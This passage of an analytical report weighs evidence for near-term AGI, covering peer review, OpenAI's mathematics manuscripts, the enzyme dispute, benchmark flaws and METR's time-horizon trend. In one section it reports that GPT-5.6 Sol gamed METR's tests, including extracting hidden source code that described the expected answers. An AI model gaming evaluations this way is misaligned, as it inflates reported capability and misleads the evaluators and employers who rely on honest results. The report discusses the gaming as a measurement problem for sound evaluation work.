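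The alternative is to let the model's parameters change during use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a separate module that keeps adjusting them to take in new experience, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can train without changing the rest. The technique exists but has known difficulties. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that changed every day would also need constant safety testing, and a company with millions of customers would have to keep each customer's lessons separate. Engineers may well overcome these obstacles, though they have known about catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s.

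A fairly simple experiment could test whether notes are enough for a model to learn on the job. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same office job and wipe one copy's notes every Friday. If the lead of the copy that keeps its notes is still growing after six months, notes can serve as a form of learning, and today's systems look like early versions of general intelligence. If the lead stops growing after a few weeks, they look more like a separate technology, at least to anyone who counts learning on the job as part of AGI.

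The planner in the earlier example gave K a probability of 40%, which led to an estimate of 26% for AGI within ten years. Suppose a good result from the experiment would raise K's probability to 60% and a bad one would lower it to 20%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the AGI estimate would rise to 34% or fall to 18%. Both are above the 10% at which the example programme of security work and testing breaks even, so the planner could approve the programme without waiting for the experiment.

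## Peer-reviewed and independently checked demonstrations

Much of the evidence for near-term AGI comes from companies that benefit when people believe in it. Skeptics therefore ask who else has checked the results, and some accept only peer-reviewed papers. No such paper demonstrates AGI, so they conclude that AGI is not a serious prospect. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what peer review can establish and whether anyone should expect such a paper yet.

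### What peer reviewers check

A journal or conference sends each paper to a few experts, who judge whether the method is sound, the conclusions follow from the reported evidence, and the work is new. They rarely rerun the experiments. With a commercial AI model they usually can't, because the company keeps the parameters secret and may have replaced the model by the time they read the paper.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers' verdicts also vary. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

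Published mathematics contains mistakes too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how the start-up Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, into a form that a computer can check. In the process, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so the theorems still held even though reviewers had missed mistakes in the proofs.

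Peer review can also make a company disclose more. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put its R1 model through review at Nature in 2025 and added details about training data and safety in response to the reviewers. But the reviewers did not retrain the model to see whether they got the same result.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, published in Nature, is one of the strongest AI results to pass journal review. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system solved a fourth. Their combined score would have earned a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in all. Lean had checked the proofs, so Nature's reviewers did not have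 to take them on trust. But AlphaProof does only mathematics, so the paper is not evidence of general ability.

### Six ways to check a claim

| Kind of check | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Little beyond the company's reputation | Almost anything |
| Preprint | Outsiders can read the method and evidence | Perhaps nobody has checked them |
| Outside run on hidden tasks | The developer neither sets nor marks the test | Faulty or leaked questions |
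| Machine-checked proof | The formal conclusion follows from the formal premises | The formal statement may not be the intended one, or may not be new |
| Journal review | Experts find the reasoning and evidence credible | Anything the reviewers did not rerun |
| Replication | Another team gets the same result | Both teams may share a faulty design |

The order is rough. A machine check is more reliable than journal review for confirming that a theorem is true, but it cannot establish that the theorem matters. ARC Prize's verified scores are an example of outside testing on hidden tasks.

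An episode from October 2025 shows why company statements rank lowest as evidence. Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

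### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's later claims were far better documented. In August 2026 it published ten results on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. Willison (2026) noted that each result had cost less than $2,000, by OpenAI's account, but that the company had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

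On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, from a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI did not publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks it should. The list could show which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

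Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, with some errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that people may need years to check everything and that some results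 were already known.

A Lean proof still needs some human checking, because Lean verifies the theorem written in its language and a person has to confirm that this is the theorem the paper claims. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how the two theorems can differ. The company published it on 8 September as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and formalised it in another 17, and that the institute awarding the prize called the problem "apparently" solved.

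A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) goes through the differences line by line. At one point, the written proof takes out the fourth power of a certain function and the Lean proof takes out only the second, so the two then need different bounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. The theorem is therefore probably true, but nobody has machine-checked the argument in the written paper.

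OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind particle physics, is much weaker evidence because it is so far only a company statement. The company says its model has proved that the theory is mathematically well founded, which is part of another Millennium problem. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it.

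It is harder to check how the model worked than whether its theorems are true. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A group of mathematicians advised only on how to publish the results, and it has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Engadget wrongly described the group as having confirmed the results.

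Lean proofs cover the main results of 42% of the 372 families, so about 156 main results would stand even if all the others turned out to be wrong. That is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have written, and it should raise K, the probability that known methods suffice for AGI. But the increase should be modest, because a computer can check a proof but not the judgement of a manager or a biologist.

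### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It belongs to the reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the search narrowed these to 3,500 and then to the 20 most promising, and one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the work.

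Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that they had identified the key combination more than a year earlier but had not published it. They had also shared important findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

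Mestre's account supports part of Anthropic's claim, because the pattern is probably real if a separate group also found it. The account counts against the claim of novelty, although Anthropic could still have been the first to announce the pattern. It leaves open whether Claude worked independently, which is the question that bears on AGI. If Claude did, its agents found in less than a day what had taken specialists much longer, which would be impressive even if the specialists found it first. If unpublished findings had reached the model, the result would be little more than a literature search.

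Peer review would not settle this, because referees can't inspect the training data. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, which would help show how much its scientists guided the search. A cleaner test would use an unpublished finding that nobody had typed into a chatbot.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind in AI research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training set. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and internet access to write a paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper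 as a conference reviewer would.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, whereas 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' weakness was judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on tiny data sets and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In 15 rounds of AI self-review, no review recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

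Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are also known for doubting forecasts of rapid progress. However, the team published the reviews, and when it repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it found much the same failures. The results are good evidence about models of mid-2026, but newer models have since replaced those.

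Other AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can easily submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a noisy review process accepts 5% of bad papers, a developer who submits 50 bad papers has a 92% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An acceptance is therefore close to worthless as evidence unless the developer also reports the number of rejections. Sakana disclosed all three attempts, so the problem is smaller in its case.

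### When the test itself is faulty

Benchmarks avoid much of the noise in peer review, but only if the questions are sound and the developer hasn't seen them. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, had problems with both. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had managed about 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became known only after the announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3, it scored about 10%. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because the released model and the settings were different, but the late disclosure gave outsiders good reason to doubt a result that may have been honest.

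In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the questions after finding errors in 42% of them. Models had lost marks for correct answers where the official answer was wrong. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected hardest tier, and Epoch declared that tier saturated. When the tier launched 14 months earlier, the best score was about 5%. That score was on the uncorrected problems, but the rise is still real evidence of progress.

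Open problems have no known answers that could leak. In a fixed-budget run on 68 open Erdős problems, AI solved two. With so few problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The result is still informative because it includes the failures. A reader who saw only the two solutions, or only the 97.6%, would get a very different picture of the technology.

SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, had similar flaws. It measures whether models can repair real faults in open-source programs, using tests that the models can't see. Professional developers had screened its 500 problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and it stopped using the benchmark. The faulty tests lowered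 models' scores and the leaked problems raised them, but these errors may not cancel out.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an audit that undermined a test on which its own models scored well. But companies choose which audits to publish, and they have a large stake in the results. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out that success in research mathematics makes AGI seem closer, which could help OpenAI before a stock-market listing at a reported valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The company's claims should therefore be checked, though its financial interest doesn't mean they are false.

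### Why no paper demonstrates AGI

The lack of a peer-reviewed demonstration of AGI, which skeptics cite, is almost no evidence about whether AGI is five years away or fifty (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Nobody can publish such a demonstration before AGI exists, so people who hold either view would expect no such paper today.

The argument does work against anyone who claims that AGI is already here. It also becomes much better if skeptics ask for results that a system short of AGI could achieve. More machine-checked theorems would now add little, since both sides expect them. The most informative results would come from work that a computer can't mark:

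- agents answer unpublished research questions well enough to satisfy the people who spent months on them;
- an AI system predicts the function of an unknown enzyme, and two outside laboratories confirm it;
- an agent keeps improving at an unfamiliar job for six months, in a trial that its developer doesn't run.

Suppose a funder repeats the test by Kirgis and colleagues with 20 papers and counts five acceptances as a pass. Suppose also, using invented figures, that agents have a 60% chance of passing by the end of 2027 if near-term AGI is coming and a 15% chance if it is not. A pass would multiply the odds of near-term AGI by 4 and raise the earlier planner's estimate from 26% to about 58%, while a failure would lower it to about 14%.

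### Checking at the speed of new models

Journals publish too slowly to be the only source of independently checked results. DeepMind announced AlphaProof's silver-medal score in July 2024, and Nature published the paper in November 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI reported that a general language model had scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, enough for gold, in a test the company ran itself with former medallists as graders. The R1 paper took about eight months to go from preprint to publication. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in a few months of 2026, so the developer has usually replaced a model by the time a paper about it is published.

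Because peer review delays publication, a finding that a model could not do something in 2025 may be out of date when it appears, but if a paper shows that a model could do something, newer models probably can too. A funder who reads only journals will therefore tend to underestimate current systems, even if every paper is correct.

Funders don't have to wait for journals, because they can pay for checks that take weeks:

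| Reason for doubt | What a funder could commission |
|---|---|
| The developer trained on the test | New questions every month, under strict access controls |
| The developer reports only successes | A list of tasks fixed in advance, with every result published |
| The formal theorem differs from the claimed one | Outside mathematicians who write the formal statement first |
| Users' unpublished work reached the model | Findings that nobody has entered into a chatbot |
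| Outsiders can't repeat the result | Access to an unchanged copy of the model for a second team |

Some of this exists already. The Lean project runs a public leaderboard where reviewers vet new problems and software verifies the solutions. Leading mathematicians set ten research problems from their own fields for a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness in this challenge "is hard to establish without expert review". Sarma and colleagues recommend monthly renewal and held-out test sets, funded by governments and philanthropists. Expert time is likely to be the main constraint. Running the models for 20 tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues would cost about $60,000, but each test needs specialists who have an unpublished paper to offer and can spend days grading.

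Lack of access also limits independent checking, because no outside team can repeat OpenAI's October results while the company keeps the model private. A government could make access for independent testers a condition of contracts or subsidies. A philanthropist has less leverage and may have to settle for testing commercially available models.

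## Capability trends and how far they can be extended

A funder with excellent tests of today's models still has to estimate what models will do in five or ten years. Many forecasters do this by extending a trend, and the one they cite most often is growth in the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published it since March 2025. If the horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, then sometime in 2027 agents should be able to finish month-long software projects about half the time.

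### How METR measures the time horizon

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One 3-second task is to identify which of four file names belongs to a program, a 9-minute task is to repair the input to a molecular simulation, and an 8-hour task is to make a trading program run 30 times faster.

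The researchers timed skilled professionals on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model tries each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt. Finally, the researchers fit a curve for each model:

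P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. A model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

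| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating |
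| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from a larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. On that set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Counting models back to 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days.

In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had wrongly penalised steep curves. This made the fitted curves too flat, which exaggerated the horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent figures by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January values do not.

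Astra's figure comes from a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

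### Extending the line to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to 167 hours, the working time in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees typically start to become productive after about that long, so an agent with that horizon might be able to pick up the background a job requires. Reaching 167 hours takes about 3.8 doublings from 12 hours, or log₂(167 ÷ 12), and about 2.1 from a 40-hour week.

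| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 6 months (March 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 8 months (May 2027) |
| 196 days | 24 to 25 months (early 2028) | 13 months (October 2027) |

The projected date of a month-long horizon depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the starting value. Excluding METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which delays that date by about three months if the horizon doubles every four months. Using the long-run growth rate instead of the fastest one delays it by more than a year.

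Requiring higher reliability also pushes the date back. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 5.4 doublings, or about 21 months at four months per doubling. If the true figure were 3.1 hours, it would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 months.

Sarma and colleagues proposed rethinking plans once AI can complete multiweek software projects. Two working weeks is only one doubling beyond Astra's reported horizon, so a funder who adopts this trigger should decide soon whether a 50% success rate on METR's tasks would meet it.

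### From the trend to AGI

The argument that the trend leads to near-term AGI has four premises:

1. The time horizon measures a real ability to finish long tasks.
2. It will keep growing at something like its recent pace.
3. Success on METR's tasks carries over to most other work.
4. A system that can do month-long tasks in most kinds of work is AGI.

Suppose a planner gives these premises invented probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The argument then has about a 19% chance of succeeding. If the planner also allows a 5% chance of AGI within ten years even if the argument fails, the total is about 23%. A skeptic who thinks carry-over to other work is only half as likely gets a total of about 14%. Both totals exceed the example programme's break-even probability of 10%.

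### Few tasks, noisy scores and cheating

The long end of the chart depends on very few tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress during 2025 depended largely on 14 tasks of one to four hours. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. One of METR's authors responded to criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* by saying the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

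Those error bars are wide, with METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 running from under three hours to over twelve. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements cannot clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR's David Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a remark quoted by Understanding AI.

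However, noise of this size cannot explain the long-run rise. The horizon went from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours in 42 months, which is 9.4 doublings, or one every four and a half months. Even if the first and last figures were each off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the average doubling time would still be between 3.7 and 5.7 months. Kwa and colleagues add that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so they trust the slope more than any single value.

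Over shorter periods, the noise can matter a lot. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several growth curves that imply different dates. After Opus 4.6 came out, Understanding AI cautioned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. A planner should therefore use a range of doubling times.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The last estimate would mean that the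 model had already passed the 167-hour mark.

METR doesn't consider any of these three figures robust. The lowest is probably the best guide for an employer, who gains nothing from a faked result. It may underestimate what Sol could do if it worked honestly, but other benchmark results led METR to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Nathan Witkin, one of the chart's harshest critics, thinks it should not change our estimates at all, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. That seems too strong. Slow human testers could make every horizon too long, but that wouldn't explain why later models finish tasks that GPT-4 failed. Training on similar tasks could explain it, but growth continued after METR added new tasks in November. A ratio slightly above 1 is easier to defend. Even a ratio of 1.5 would raise a planner's estimate from 26% to about 35%, if the planner had not already counted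 the trend.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the solver is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their scores improved at about the same rate as on the cleaner ones. Even the messiest tasks were tidier than much office work, so this is only partial evidence that the trend extends to most jobs.

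METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), says that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the growth trends as similar across fields. If that holds, a gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would trail software by about two years.

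Some evidence doesn't fit even this account. OpenAI found that models' success rates on a set of real freelance programming jobs did not correlate with what the jobs paid, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

Naam makes a more damaging comparison, using data that Google and OpenAI published on their own staff's use of AI. Google's models completed tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success. He puts OpenAI's figure at 16 minutes, after adjusting it up for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks would be 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

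Part of that gap arises because the two methods time different people. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to them, while company staff know their own projects well. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Adjusting for a difference of that size would shrink OpenAI's 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold, or one to three doublings.

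Naam's second claim, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If ordinary work really improves more slowly than benchmarks, extending the benchmark line will give dates that are too early, and the error will grow with every year of extrapolation. But four months is a short period, and staff may give agents harder and vaguer assignments as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Testing each new model on the same sample of ordinary assignments would distinguish between the two explanations.

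METR's November update included some work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two exercises are a small sample, but they are a good reason to consider gains less likely to carry over to such work than to continue in software.

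### Reliability

An agent that fails half the time is of little use to an employer who can't easily check its work. Marcus makes this complaint about the technology in general, and the 50% threshold is open to the same objection. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

The fitted curve gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1/β).

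The 80% horizon is h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of models up to early 2025 were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6 and an 80% horizon of just over an hour, about a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon.

Nobody can extend the calculation to a 99% success rate with any confidence. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6's horizon at 99% would be about 20 seconds. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has suggested a different model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With the same 12-hour horizon at 50%, his model gives about 10 minutes at 99%, which is 30 times as long. To measure the 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

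Supporters of the trend can reply that reliability is improving too. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 204 days at 80% reliability, almost the same as the 207 days at 50%. If the two rates stay close, stricter standards delay the projected date but don't eliminate it.

Letting an agent retry a task would help less than supporters might expect, because attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed third was 50% per attempt, and someone could recognise a successful attempt, three attempts would raise the overall success rate only from 50% to about 63%. With independent attempts at 50%, the rate would rise to 87.5%.

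### Whether month-long tasks would be enough

Kwa and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who defined a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the task. They stress that reaching the 167-hour mark, a one-month horizon, on software tasks is a weaker achievement, because Ngo's definition also covers other kinds of work.

Even within software, a month of employment involves more than completing a month-long task. METR's tasks are self-contained, and none involves ongoing interaction with a person. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with ordinary guidance from a manager, or could do the whole job unaided, but METR has no tasks that would answer this question.

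A long horizon would still be some evidence about continual learning, because an agent can't finish a 167-hour project without keeping track of what it has found and correcting its early mistakes. But the horizon does not measure whether the agent retains skills from one project to the next.

Kwa sees a good argument that the curve will eventually steepen. A system that could do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. It is hard to know when the steepening would start. Kwa writes that in one well-known forecasting model, a single assumption about this can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

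### The Epoch index and the British cyber tests

Two other series can be used to check METR's. One of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months.

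The rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already tested, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. If five points matched one doubling for those models, the two series were bound to show about the same pace over the period they shared. The index does show that progress extended beyond METR's particular tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its horizons directly from METR, so it adds no new measurements.

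The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without help, again based on how long the tasks take experts. In 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, but the estimate predates all 2026 models and is probably out of date. The institute uses its own staff and tasks, so its series is more independent of METR's than Epoch's is. But both the institute and METR test the same companies' models, mostly on problems with checkable answers, and METR now runs its tests on software that the institute developed. If models are generally worse at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, that weakness might not show up in either series.

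The series differ most on whether progress has recently accelerated. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index that includes its unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company estimated that its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If five points still equalled a doubling, that pace would shorten a four-month doubling time to about two months. METR's chart of public models shows no progress that fast.

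The unreleased models may explain the difference. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Naam adds, as another reason for caution, that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

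Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". A funder can reasonably prepare for the possibility of a two-month doubling time, but should not make it the central estimate until someone publishes the data.

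### What could slow the trend

Developers have increased the computation used to train their largest models roughly four- or fivefold a year, and this cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. It found that electricity and chip supply would be the tightest limits.

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, completing 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 150 days would take roughly 39 million chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 54 gigawatts, more than Britain's average electricity demand. Newer chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs should cut this to several gigawatts, which is still the output of several large nuclear reactors. Developers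 would have to keep finding more power to sustain the same rate of growth after 2030.

These limits matter less for the next two years than for the next ten. Suppose slower growth in computation lengthened the horizon's doubling time from four months to eight. Starting from a 40-hour week, agents would reach a horizon of one working month in about 16 months instead of 8, moving the date only from May 2027 to early 2028. But if AGI needed another ten doublings, to cover messier work and higher reliability, the same slowdown would delay it by more than three years.

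Current training methods could reach their limits sooner. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the horizon grew about tenfold a year partly because developers rapidly increased reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They could do this quickly while reinforcement learning used little of their computing budget. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget, so the post predicted that the horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

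METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year. Forecasters have also recently been too cautious. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of 2026. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". This is a reason to doubt confident predictions of an imminent plateau, though the argument about computing budgets remains plausible for 2027.

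AI could also speed up its own development. METR concluded that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the acceleration will be harder to sustain, because Anthropic would have to keep increasing its spending at the faster rate.

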